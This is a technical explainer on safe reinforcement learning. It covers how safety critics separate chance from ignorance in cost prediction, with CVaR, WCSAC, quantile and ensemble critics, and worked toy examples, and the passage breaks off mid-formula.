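# Separating epistemic from aleatoric risk in reinforcement-learning safety critics

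## Why a safety critic must tell chance from ignorance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward alone is a poor guide when an error can break a robot or injure a person, so safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm separately. A safety critic is a learned function that predicts how much cost will follow an action.

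A safety critic may predict high risk for two reasons. The action may be dangerous by chance, like driving on a road that has black ice on some mornings, or the critic may not have learned yet what the action does, in which case the action may be safe. The literature calls the first aleatoric risk and the second epistemic risk. More data of the right kind reduces only epistemic risk. An agent that mistakes epistemic risk for aleatoric risk can avoid a harmless action permanently, and an agent that overlooks epistemic risk can take an action whose harm it has never encountered.

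### Costs, limits and critics

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a according to its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It receives a reward and a cost, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on s and a. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, give a current version of the definition. The cost return after an action is the discounted sum of the costs that follow it:

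Z(s, a) = c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. Z is random because the world can respond differently to the same action and the policy can draw different actions later. Its mean is Q_c(s, a), and Q_r(s, a) is the corresponding mean for reward. The agent must maximize Q_r while keeping Q_c, averaged over the states it visits, at or below a cost limit d. Li and colleagues point out that this limit should hold while the agent gathers data as well as afterwards. Methods that learn from stored experience from older policies do not meet this requirement by themselves.

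If cost and reward are combined into one number, a designer has to fix the exchange rate between harm and performance before training, and cannot check in advance that it will produce the desired safety. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) makes this argument for keeping cost separate from reward. It gives the example of an electric vehicle, where the cost of an action is the electricity it uses and the limit is the battery's capacity. Engineers often know a limit like this but rarely know the exchange rate.

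Nobody hands the agent Q_c, so the critic has to learn it. The standard method is the Bellman update. After a step that cost c and led to the state s′, where the policy picks a′, the training procedure computes a target,

c + γQ_c(s′, a′),

and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between its prediction for (s, a) and this target. Suppose the critic predicted 3, the step cost 1, the prediction for the next state and action is 4, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 4.96, and the prediction moves some way from 3 towards it. Two consequences matter later. The target contains one of the critic's own predictions, so an error in one state spreads to the states that lead there. And an action that the agent has never taken produces no target of its own. The critic still outputs a number for it, extrapolated from other actions, and nothing about that number marks it as a guess.

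The term "safety critic" goes back to *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020). Its method, SQRL, trained the critic to predict the discounted probability of a future failure, such as a robot's fall, instead of an accumulated cost.

Designers use such a critic in two ways. One is as a constraint on the policy. Training then maximises

Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a weight on cost. It rises while the predicted cost exceeds the limit and falls while the prediction is within it. The constraint works on averages and shapes what the policy becomes over many updates, but it does not stop any particular action.

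The critic's other use is to filter single actions. The agent draws several candidate actions, discards those whose predicted danger exceeds a threshold, and picks among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least dangerous. SQRL uses the critic in both ways, and one of its experiments shows how directly the threshold controls behaviour. In a simulated world with a narrow bridge between two pits of lava, an agent that tolerated a failure probability of 0.2 went straight between the pits, while one that tolerated 0.05 took the long way round.

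A filter has the advantage of taking effect immediately. But it also blocks actions that the critic wrongly predicts are unsafe, and a blocked action yields no data that could correct the prediction. The constraint has the same problem, though it develops more slowly, as the policy learns to avoid actions the critic predicts are unsafe.

### Chance, ignorance and the worst outcomes

Stachowicz and Levine (2024) define the two kinds of uncertainty in *RACER*, a method they tested on a small off-road car, and their definitions also apply to cost. Aleatoric uncertainty is the irreducible randomness of what follows an action. In traffic, much of it comes from the unpredictable behaviour of other road users, which *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) treats as the source of chance. "Irreducible" has to mean irreducible given what the agent can observe,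 since a better sensor can make a seemingly random outcome predictable.

Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the true distribution of outcomes. Stachowicz and Levine attribute it both to incomplete data and to data that the agent has stored but not yet fitted in training. They say that chance dominates once training has converged, but that ignorance contributes more than chance to catastrophic failures during training.

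The common way to estimate ignorance is to use an ensemble of critics trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. Their predictions converge where data is plentiful but can differ where it is missing. The spread of their predictions for one state and action is the ensemble's disagreement. *BCPPO* (2026), which penalises this disagreement, states that it can reflect thin data coverage or unstable training, but does not prove an action unsafe or capture randomness in the outcomes.

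Chance needs a different measure, because a mean doesn't show how much the cost varies between episodes. Yang gives a two-step example in which the agent can either move at each step, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for no reward and no cost. The cost limit is 1.8. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, which meets the limit, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the limit with a cost of 2.

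Risk-averse methods therefore put the limit on the bad end of the distribution. Their usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the mean cost over the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of outcomes does not exceed. With α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and with α = 0.05 it gives the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes, so a smaller α means more caution. Some formulas count from the other end, so their 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 here. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses both conventions.

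### Two passages with the same prediction

Suppose an agent makes one crossing a day, and each crossing is a separate episode with a cost limit of 5. The agent has an ensemble of ten critics that each predict the distribution of cost as well as the mean.

Passage A is familiar. A guard, whom the agent cannot see beforehand, is there one day in ten, independently of the day before. Crossing costs 20 with the guard and 2 without. The agent has crossed so often that all ten critics agree: 2 with probability 0.9, and 20 with probability 0.1. (McCarthy and colleagues use a grid world of this type, GuardedMaze, in which the short path to the goal is usually cheap but occasionally costs far more than the limit.)

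The agent has not tried Passage B. Its cost is the same on every crossing, either 2 or 20, but the agent does not know which. Nine critics predict 2 and one predicts 20. No critic predicts any variation from day to day.

The obvious way to combine the ten predictions is to pool them, giving each critic equal weight. For A, every critic already predicts 2 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1, so pooling changes nothing. For B, nine critics predict 2 and one predicts 20, so pooling gives the same distribution as for A.

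| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| What the critics predict | All ten: 2 (probability 0.9) or 20 (probability 0.1) | Nine: always 2. One: always 20 |
| Mean of the pooled distribution | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Standard deviation of the pooled distribution | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 20 | 20 |
| Spread of the ten predicted means | 0 | 5.4 |

The mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. The worst 5% of outcomes are all 20, because they fall within the worst tenth. A limit of 5 on the mean therefore admits both passages, while the same limit on the worst 5% rules both out. Tuning α does not help. For any α of 0.1 or more, the CVaR of either passage is 2 + 1.8/α, which falls to 5 at α = 0.6, so the limit rules out both passages below 0.6 and admits both from there upwards. No other measure computed from the pooled distribution can separate the passages, because that distribution is the same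 for both. The difference between them is in the last row of the table, and pooling discards it.

The same loss occurs outside safety. Suppose a network predicts whether a person will label a drawing a rabbit or a duck, and gives each label a probability of one half. People may split evenly over the drawing, or the network may have had too little training data. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, observe that a joint prediction of two labels for the same drawing can separate these cases, while a single prediction cannot. Learning the first person's label determines the second if the network lacked data, but leaves the second at one half if the drawing is ambiguous. The paper also proves that in some decision problems a system can predict single outcomes almost perfectly, by the usual score, and still act no better than at random; accurate joint predictions rule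 out this failure.

### Twenty crossings

For the passages, a joint prediction is a prediction about several crossings. On passage A, the chance that two crossings both cost 20 is 1%. On passage B, the second crossing must cost the same as the first, so the chance is 10% if we read the critics' votes as probabilities. After a first crossing that cost 2, the chance that the next one costs 20 is still 10% on A but zero on B.

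Over 20 crossings, the two passages carry very different risks. The chance of meeting the guard at least once on A is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the agent should expect two bad crossings. On B, the chance of any bad crossing stays at 10% however many crossings the agent plans, and the first crossing reveals whether the passage is bad. If that crossing incurs a cost of 20, the agent can avoid B from then on, so it has only one bad crossing.

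The two passages call for different decisions. For A, the designer only has to decide how much bad luck is acceptable. If the worst 5% of days must stay within the limit, the agent should always refuse A, because more crossings would not change the odds. For B, if the agent can tolerate one cost of 20, it should cross once and then decide. Judging by the critics' votes, permanently refusing B has a 90% chance of giving up a passage that costs 2 every day and satisfies even the strictest limit.

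B is simpler than a real case, partly because it assumes an ideal learner that resolves its uncertainty after the first crossing. A neural network changes its predictions in small steps, so if the ensemble has not learned enough from a bad crossing by the next morning, the agent may lose 20 again.

The votes are the weaker assumption, because one dissenting critic in ten is not a measured frequency of one in ten. *JUCAL* (2026), a work on ensembles in classification, notes that all members learn from the same data and can be treated as independent only once that data is taken as given. Misleading data can therefore make all ten critics wrong together. The 88% for passage A comes from many observed crossings, while the 10% for passage B depends on how ten networks happened to extrapolate.

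The advice about B has a serious exception. If the bad outcome destroys the agent, it can't use anything it learns from a bad first crossing, because it makes no second decision. For that first crossing, the two passages are equivalent, since each carries a 10% chance of destruction, and the pooled prediction contains all the relevant information. They differ afterwards because an agent that survives B once is safe there for good, but it faces the same risk on A every day. Many real failures fall between usable lessons and destruction. For the robots that Stachowicz and Levine have in mind, a crash can damage the machine and requires a costly rescue by a person, but the robot can still use what it learns. Srinivasan and colleagues let their agent fail in a training environment where failure is acceptable, then use the critic learned there to guard it on the dangerous task. This helps to the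 extent that the two environments share the same dangers.

The severity of a bad outcome also explains why published methods respond to ignorance in opposite ways. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that uses the highest expected cost among four critics, so disagreement makes it more cautious. Applied to the ten critics above, the same rule would give 3.8 for A and 20 for B, so it would admit the passage with the guard and block the untried one. Blocking B is defensible if a crossing can destroy the agent, but wasteful if a bad crossing is merely unpleasant. McCarthy and colleagues instead use an agent that is averse to chance but optimistic about costs it has not yet learned, and it explores where its cost critics disagree.

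### Four combinations

Chance and ignorance can each be low or high, which gives four cases.

| | Low ignorance | High ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance | A familiar passage that costs the same every day. Compare the cost with the limit and decide. | Passage B. Try it once if the agent can afford the bad outcome, then decide. Otherwise learn about it in simulation or stay away. |
| High chance | Passage A. Decide how much bad luck is acceptable, with a limit on CVaR if rare harm matters. More data will not lower the risk. | An untried passage that may have a guard of its own. Try it several times under the same condition, then treat whatever variation remains as chance. |

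A critic that predicts the whole distribution of cost estimates chance, an ensemble estimates ignorance, and formulas exist that split the total uncertainty between the two. Where ignorance is high, however, the estimate of chance is also unreliable. *JUCAL* illustrates the problem with two patterns of ensemble predictions. In one, every member is certain but the members contradict each other, which nominally means little chance and much ignorance. In the other, the members also disagree about how much chance there is. The paper recommends treating both as high ignorance in practice.

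The two right-hand cases therefore look much the same to the agent before the first trial. One crossing was enough for passage B only because the agent knew that its cost never varies. Suppose instead that the dissenting critic had predicted a cost of 20 on half of all days. A first crossing at a cost of 2 would then lower the probability that this critic is right from 10% to about 5%, and the first five crossings would all have to come in at 2 to lower it below 0.5%.

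## Learning how cost varies by chance

A limit on the mean cost allows Passage A, even though one crossing in ten has a cost of 20. Worst-case constrained methods therefore learn the distribution of the cost return and apply the limit to its CVaR. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) developed one such method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (*WCSAC*), which several later authors extend or use as a baseline.

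WCSAC builds on soft actor-critic, which trains a policy (the actor) together with its critics. Soft actor-critic stores every step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. It also adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, so that the policy keeps trying different actions. WCSAC leaves the reward side unchanged and replaces the safety critic.

### A mean and a variance

The 2021 version assumes that the cost return follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two numbers then describe it completely, and WCSAC trains one network for each. The network for the mean learns by the ordinary Bellman update. The variance V has a similar equation, which takes the mean of the squared cost return and subtracts the square of its mean:

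V(s, a) = c² + 2γc E[Q_c′] + γ² E[V′ + (Q_c′)²] − Q_c(s, a)²

The primes mark values at the next state and action, and E is the average over them. Substituting the Bellman equation for Q_c(s, a) cancels most of the terms:

V(s, a) = γ² (E[V′] + Var[Q_c′])

The variance of an action's cost comes from both the randomness that will remain after the next step and the differences in mean cost between the states that step may lead to.

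We can apply the equation to Passage A by splitting the crossing into two steps. The agent enters at zero cost, then either meets the guard or does not. Nothing random remains once that is settled, so V′ is zero. The next mean is 2 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1, so the variance without discounting is 29.16. Its square root is 5.4, the standard deviation in the first table above.

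In training, however, the critic receives one next state at a time. A crossing without the guard gives a variance target of 2² − 3.8², or about −10.4, and a crossing with the guard gives 20² − 3.8², or about 385.6. Over many crossings, these targets average about 29.2. Only the one crossing in ten with the guard shows that the cost varies, so a batch without any such crossings pushes the estimate far too low.

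For each sampled step, training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and target means plus the squared difference between the predicted and target standard deviations. For two bell curves, this sum is the square of the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one curve into the other.

### From the variance to the worst outcomes

The Gaussian assumption pays off in a closed formula for CVaR:

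CVaR_α = Q_c + k_α √V, where k_α = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point with a fraction α of the distribution below it. The factor k_α is the number of standard deviations added to the mean, and it increases with caution. It is 0 for α = 1, 0.80 for the worst half of outcomes, 1.75 for the worst 10% and 2.06 for the worst 5%.

For the worst 5% of crossings of Passage A, the formula gives an average cost of 3.8 + 2.06 × 5.4, or about 14.9. The true value is 20. The critic's mean and variance are exactly right, but its tail estimate is wrong because a bell curve with that mean and variance assigns probability to costs that never occur, including about 24% to negative costs. With a limit of 15 on the worst 5%, a Gaussian critic would admit Passage A, even though its worst 5% of crossings all cost 20.

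The Gaussian formula can also overestimate CVaR. For the worst half of outcomes, it gives 8.1 for Passage A, while the true value is 5.6. With our limit of 5, the passage is allowed from α = 0.6 upwards under the true CVaR, but only from about 0.88 under the Gaussian one. A designer can't correct for this with a fixed safety margin, because even the sign of the error depends on α and the shape of the real distribution.

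### The constraint and its multiplier

WCSAC puts this CVaR wherever the ordinary constrained method has the mean. The policy learns to maximise

Q_r(s, a) − λ CVaR_α(s, a),

plus the bonus for randomness, and the multiplier λ adjusts itself by gradient descent on λ(d − CVaR_α), averaged over states from the replay buffer. The multiplier therefore responds to the average CVaR instead of the mean cost. With α = 1 the standard deviation drops out, and what remains is SAC-Lagrangian, the usual method with a limit on the mean and the natural baseline.

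Engineers set limits on the undiscounted total cost, but the critic predicts discounted cost, so the limit must be converted. The conversion assumes that every step of an episode incurs the same cost, so a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 2.5 at γ = 0.99. This assumption is only rough, as the method's designers acknowledge, because many episodes incur no cost early on.

In the 2021 experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal on a map with a hazardous area. Each step in that area cost 1, and the limit was 15 per episode. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit with a mean cost of 14.3, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 141.8, so nearly all of its cost came from one episode in ten. WCSAC with α = 0.1 reduced the average for the worst 10% to 14.3, but its return was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian. Some of the improvement may be luck, because Yang and colleagues trained each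 method only three times. Even with α = 0.9, which is almost the same as limiting the mean, WCSAC's worst 10% averaged only 31.4, and its return was higher than SAC-Lagrangian's.

### Learning the shape of the distribution

A year later, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) replaced the bell-curve critic with an implicit quantile network. The network takes a state, an action and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the cost that a fraction τ of outcomes do not exceed. This is the function F⁻¹ in the definition of CVaR, so the network can represent a distribution of any shape.

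It learns by quantile regression. Let δ be the target minus the prediction. The loss is

τδ when δ is positive, and (1 − τ)|δ| when δ is negative.

For τ = 0.95, a prediction that is too low therefore counts 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Suppose the prediction for Passage A is between 2 and 20. Crossings with the guard pull it up with a weight of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and quiet crossings pull it down with a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so it rises to 20. For τ = 0.85, the weights are 0.085 up and 0.135 down, so it falls to 2. The direction changes at τ = 0.9, where the true quantile jumps from 2 to 20.

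The target comes from a Bellman update for whole distributions. Training draws a separate random fraction τ′, takes the critic's estimate of that quantile of the cost from the next state onward, discounts it and adds the cost of the current step. To calculate CVaR, the method draws fractions between 1 − α and 1 and averages the critic's outputs. For the worst 5% of outcomes in Passage A, these outputs are all 20.

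In practice, the loss is a Huber loss, which is rounded near its minimum. The rounding makes training smoother but can bias the learned distribution. With a rounding threshold of 1, the value used in the experiments, a fully trained critic would estimate the worst 5% of Passage A at about 19.8. This error is small compared with the Gaussian critic's error of 5.

Yang and colleagues first compared the two critics in a game about spies, whose missions yield information (the reward) and leave traces (the cost). In one variant, every spy completes 100 missions, and the total cost is close to a bell curve. In the other, spies who learn too little in their first five missions retire early, so total costs form two clusters. With a limit on the worst 10% of outcomes, both critics met it in the bell-shaped variant. In the two-cluster variant, the quantile critic met the limit at every level of caution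 tested, but the Gaussian critic met it only for α between 0.7 and 1. At lower values of α, which a cautious designer would choose, the Gaussian critic exceeded the limit, and by more as α fell.

They then trained both versions on three robot navigation tasks, with a limit on the worst half of episodes (α = 0.5).

| Task and limit | Worst half, Gaussian | Worst half, quantile | Return, Gaussian | Return, quantile |
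|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv, 8 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| PointGoal, 25 | 38.3 | 22.6 | 19.5 | 9.2 |
| CarButton, 25 | 63.0 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

With the quantile critic, the agent stayed within the cost limit on every task, but it made almost no progress on CarButton, where a simulated car must press the right button among moving obstacles.

The shape of the distribution cannot fully explain the gap. With α = 1, only the mean matters, and the Gaussian formula adds nothing to it. Yet the Gaussian version exceeded the limit of 25, with mean costs of 40.4 on PointGoal and 65.0 on CarButton, while the quantile version averaged 23.4 and 24.0. So the quantile critic must also have improved control of the mean. The authors suspect that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting, but they did not test this.

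They found that the Gaussian version's multiplier, λ, dropped early to a small value on both harder tasks and stayed there, although the real costs were far above the limit. The critic's estimate had apparently settled below the limit, and since λ responds to that estimate, nothing pushed the policy to reduce cost further.

### The tail of a state and the tail of an episode

Even a perfect quantile critic would not guarantee that the worst episodes stay within the limit, because it calculates CVaR separately for each state. Suppose a lookout now tells the agent every morning whether the guard is at Passage A, and the agent crosses either way. Each day's cost is then known in advance, so CVaR is 20 on guarded mornings and 2 on the others. WCSAC's multiplier responds to the average CVaR over states, which is 3.8 and within the limit of 5, even though the worst 5% of days cost 20.

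Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) make this criticism in general form in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, arguing that WCSAC limits an average of risk measures when it should limit the risk of the cost return. They say this is why WCSAC's costs hardly changed between α = 0.25 and α = 1 in their tests. A second mismatch is that a state's CVaR counts only future cost, so an agent that has used 20 of a budget of 25 faces the same limit as one that has used nothing, unless the state includes a running total.

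*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) had already moved the limit to the whole episode. Its method estimates the mean and the mean square of the cost return across all starting states and puts both into the Gaussian formula. Differences between mornings then count as variance, so the lookout example gives 14.9 again instead of 3.8. The method also uses no multiplier. Each update searches a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy, for the best policy whose estimated CVaR meets the limit.

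The 2023 method, safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), keeps the trust region and the formula but takes the mean and mean square from a quantile critic. Its training targets combine several steps of observed cost, so they depend less on the critic's own predictions. On four navigation tasks with α = 0.25, SDAC had on average 1.78 times fewer violations than the next best method. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not a coherent risk measure, so it can break basic rules of consistency. For the worst 0.1% of outcomes, for example, it gives about 22 for Passage A, but only 20 for a passage that costs 20 every day.

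Applying CVaR to the whole episode causes time inconsistency. The plan with the lowest CVaR at the start may no longer have the lowest CVaR halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose that on nine days in ten the agent's usual road is open and costs nothing. On the tenth day the road is closed, and the agent must choose between Passage A and a detour that always costs 8. The designer requires the CVaR over the worst 10% of days to be at most 5. Seen from the start, those are exactly the days with a closed road, so the CVaR is 3.8 if the agent plans to use Passage A and 8 if it plans to take the detour. At the closed road, however, the worst 10% of crossings of Passage A cost 20, while the detour still costs 8. A critic that recalculates CVaR in every state therefore favours the detour, which exceeds the limit for the whole episode, even though Passage A would have met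 it.

An equivalent definition of CVaR points to a way out. Kim and Oh give it in the opposite convention for α; converted, it reads

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / α }.

Here ν is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the cost exceeds it. If the agent fixes ν at the start and tracks the cost so far, it can minimise the expected excess step by step without abandoning its original plan. With ν = 2, the expected excess at the closed road is 1.8 for Passage A and 6 for the detour, so the agent keeps its original plan. WCSAC doesn't track a threshold or a running total of the cost.

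The better answer depends on the purpose of the limit. An operator who pays for a year's damage to a fleet should judge from the start of the episode, but a passenger in a vehicle at the closed road may reasonably prefer the detour.

### A multiplier that follows real costs

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) addresses the weakness that disabled the Gaussian version's multiplier. It keeps WCSAC's quantile critic, and the policy still minimises that critic's CVaR for each action, but the multiplier λ responds to the costs of recent complete episodes. The method keeps a sliding window of these costs, calculates the mean of the worst fraction of them, and raises λ when that mean exceeds the limit, even if the critic underestimates the tail. However, this correction comes only after the agent has incurred the costs, and a larger λ does not help the critic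 identify which action caused them.

The method trains several reward critics, adding random noise during training to keep them different from one another. The "Langevin" in its name refers to this noise. It has only one cost critic, which it trains without the noise. When Keswani and colleagues added noise to the cost critic too, quantile regression became unstable and CVaR estimates got worse.

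They also prove that the error of the CVaR estimate is at most ε/√α, where ε is the root mean square error of the critic's quantiles and α is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. For the worst 5%, an ε of 1 can lead to a CVaR error of up to about 4.5. A designer who wants to control a smaller tail therefore needs a more accurate critic.

On ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method had the lowest mean cost in seven, counting a tie with WCSAC at zero. On Walker2d, a two-legged runner with a speed limit, its mean cost was 5.1, compared with 29.1 for WCSAC with a quantile critic. WCSAC had the lower cost on three navigation tasks, but it earned only about half as much return as the method on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and about 78% as much on PointCircle1. In a driving simulator with a very strict limit of 0.1, every method exceeded the limit. All these figures are means over test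 episodes, so they don't show how high the cost was in the worst episodes, which is what the method is designed to control.

### When the worst episodes can be brought within the limit

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy for 100 complete episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst, with a limit of 25 on that average. Five standard methods that limit mean cost all failed on navigation among hazards, with worst-10% averages between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. One of them, CPO, had a mean cost of 19 on PointGoal1, which is within the limit, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

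To fix this, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of constraints that were stricter or applied to the tail of the cost distribution, in 38 training runs. One family closely resembles the cost side of Safe Langevin, with a quantile critic for each action and a multiplier driven by the worst 10% of real episodes. None of the 16 constrained policies they fully tested on PointGoal1 came within the limit. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above roughly 130.

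This can be consistent with the table above, where the quantile version of WCSAC kept the mean cost over the worst half of PointGoal episodes at 22.6. That allows a mean of up to 113 over the worst tenth, so a policy can meet a limit on the first average and far exceed it on the second. The WCSAC runs in the table were also longer, at 4.5 million steps against 1 million in Tetteh and Fleming's main experiments.

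Results were quite different on four tasks in which simulated legged robots had a speed limit. The paper's own method, OQ-SAC, combines quantile cost critics with an exploration scheme adapted from McCarthy and colleagues. It kept the worst 10% within the cost limit in every run on three of these tasks and in four of five runs on the other, Walker2d. It never did so on four navigation tasks. Gaussian WCSAC, rerun with a fixed multiplier, kept the worst 10% within the limit on two of the legged-robot tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its worst 10% had an average cost of 179.8.

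More surprisingly, controlling the tail did not require modeling it on the two running tasks where they tested this. OQ-SAC still met the limit on both after they replaced CVaR with the mean in the policy's objective. SAC-Lagrangian also met it on both when they trained it with a lower limit on the mean, though with only one run per setting. Several methods therefore controlled the tail on these tasks, but none of those tried did so on the navigation tasks.

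They propose an explanation based on the cost and return of individual episodes. On the running tasks, 100% of OQ-SAC's episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d stayed within the cost limit, with high returns. On PointButton1, a navigation task, only 7% of episodes combined low cost with a high return. On PointGoal2, episodes had low cost only when the robot achieved almost nothing. A robot can obey a speed limit by running more slowly, but if hazards lie where it has to go, a penalty on cost discourages the task itself.

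The evidence for this is a correlation across eight tasks, and every task with a controllable tail was a running task. One experiment varied the difficulty within a single task by placing between 1 and 16 hazards in PointGoal1, but it used one run per setting and never produced a safe tail. With two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within the limit but the worst 10% had an average cost of 116.2, which shows that keeping most episodes safe does not guarantee a safe tail.

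### Spread without data

All of these critics learn the distribution of cost in their training data, which may differ from the distribution in the world. To show the critic rare events more often, Tetteh and Fleming drew a quarter of each training batch from the tenth of stored steps with the highest cost. If the buffer held only crossings of Passage A, the guard would appear in 32.5% of the training examples instead of 10%. Unless the training corrects for this, the critic would learn a mean cost of about 7.9 and reject the passage even under a limit on the mean.

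The opposite distortion arises as an agent becomes safer, because new harmless steps push old accidents out of a finite replay buffer. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore keep a separate buffer of failures. Their method uses a Gaussian cost critic with a limit on CVaR to restrict a robot's actions during exploration.

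The variance update and quantile regression both adjust this critic towards the variation in observed costs, and neither trains it to widen its prediction where observations are missing. The training therefore doesn't support Günster and colleagues' description of the critic's distribution as a way to estimate the "total uncertainty", which would include ignorance as well as chance.

The cost of Passage B never varies, so a correct distributional critic would predict a single value, whether that is 2 or 20. A critic without any data on B might predict only 2 because most passages it knows have low costs, or it might copy the two-valued distribution of Passage A because the entrances look alike. The spread of a prediction therefore doesn't show whether the critic learned it from experience or extrapolated it from other passages. The bound from Safe Langevin still holds for B, but it depends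 on the quantile error ε, which the agent cannot estimate without crossing B. Yang and colleagues, who built WCSAC to measure chance, list using epistemic uncertainty to keep training safe as future work.

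## Measuring what a safety critic has not learned

In the simplest ensembles, each critic predicts only the mean cost, and their disagreement serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This works only if the critics disagree where data is missing.

### How critics come to disagree

Training data only loosely constrains a network's output for an untried action, so each critic's prediction depends on its starting weights and its training on other actions. Ten critics that learned from the same crossings can therefore disagree about Passage B, with nine predicting 2 and one predicting 20.

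Designers can add variety by giving each critic different data. The standard method, the bootstrap, trains each critic on its own random resample of the stored steps, in which some steps appear several times and others are missing. If the agent has crossed Passage A ten times and met the guard once, a critic whose resample omits the guard predicts 2, and one whose resample contains that crossing twice predicts 5.6. The cost of a single crossing has a standard deviation of 5.4, so the typical disagreement between critics is 5.4/√10, or about 1.7. After 1,000 crossings, the disagreement falls to about 0.17, but the standard deviation of a single crossing's cost is still 5.4. Because disagreement shrinks with data, it can measure what the critics have not learned.

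Resampling does not make the critics disagree about an action the agent has never taken, because no resample contains that action. The disagreement about Passage B must therefore come from the starting weights and from how each critic generalises.

*BCPPO* uses both sources of variety. It trains five critics from separate starting weights, and each critic skips a step with probability 0.2 each time the step comes up. Most runs pass over each batch three times, so a critic has only a 0.8% chance of missing a step completely. The five critics therefore train on almost the same data, and their starting weights probably account for much of their disagreement. The trained critics' predictions had an average correlation of 0.917, but what remained after subtracting their common part still varied from critic to critic.

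Once the agent has crossed Passage A often enough, every mean-only critic in the ensemble predicts 3.8, so neither the predictions nor their disagreement reveals the guard. Adding more critics would not help, because they would also learn 3.8.

### Uncertainty about later states

The cost return of an action can be uncertain even if the agent has taken that action many times, because the action may lead somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose a cost-free corridor of three steps leads to the entrance of Passage B, and the agent has walked the corridor many times but always turned back at the entrance. If the agent's policy is now to cross B, the cost return of the first step in the corridor is almost as uncertain as the cost of crossing B.

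O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018) describe how this uncertainty travels in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*. They were concerned with reward, but the same algebra applies to cost:

U(s, a) = L(s, a) + γ² E[U(s′, a′)]

L is the local uncertainty about the immediate cost and the next state, and is roughly inversely proportional to the number of visits. E averages over the next state and action. The solution U is an upper bound on the variance of the agent's beliefs about Q_c(s, a) if the agent never returns to the same state within an episode. Like WCSAC's variance update, the equation adds the next state's variance multiplied by γ². But WCSAC also adds the spread between possible outcomes at each step, which more data does not remove, while L approaches zero as the agent learns.

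In the corridor L is zero, and at the entrance U is 5.4², or 29.2. With γ = 0.99, U at the start of the corridor is 27.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.2. If the policy instead crosses B only half the time and otherwise turns back at a known cost, the equation halves U to 13.7. The true variance is 6.9, because halving an uncertain quantity divides its variance by four. The bound therefore overstates epistemic uncertainty wherever the policy or the environment is random.

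An ensemble can pass uncertainty back without this equation if each critic computes its Bellman targets from its own predictions. Nine critics would then predict about 1.9 at the start of the corridor and one would predict 19.4. In *BCPPO*, however, all five critics learn from the same target, which comes from a separate network that predicts future cost from the state. If its estimate for the entrance is a guess of 3.8, every critic learns about 3.7 for the start of the corridor, so the critics agree there even though their value is based on a guess. They disagree only at the entrance, which is early enough for an agent that can turn round there, but a fast car may need the warning sooner.

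### A penalty on disagreement

*BCPPO* builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that improves the policy in small steps from freshly collected data. PPO scores each action by its advantage, an estimate of how much more reward or cost it brings than the policy's average in that state. With A_r and A_c for the two advantages, the policy learns from

norm(A_r) − λ norm(A_c + 0.15 R),

where norm rescales each part to mean zero and variance one over a batch, and R is the penalty on disagreement.

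To compute R, the method treats the critics' predictions for an action as a bell curve, with their average as its mean and their disagreement σ as its standard deviation. It sets a reference level 1.795σ above the mean and calculates the average amount by which a draw from the curve exceeds that level. Louis Bachelier derived the formula in 1900 to price options. Because the reference level moves with the mean, the mean cancels:

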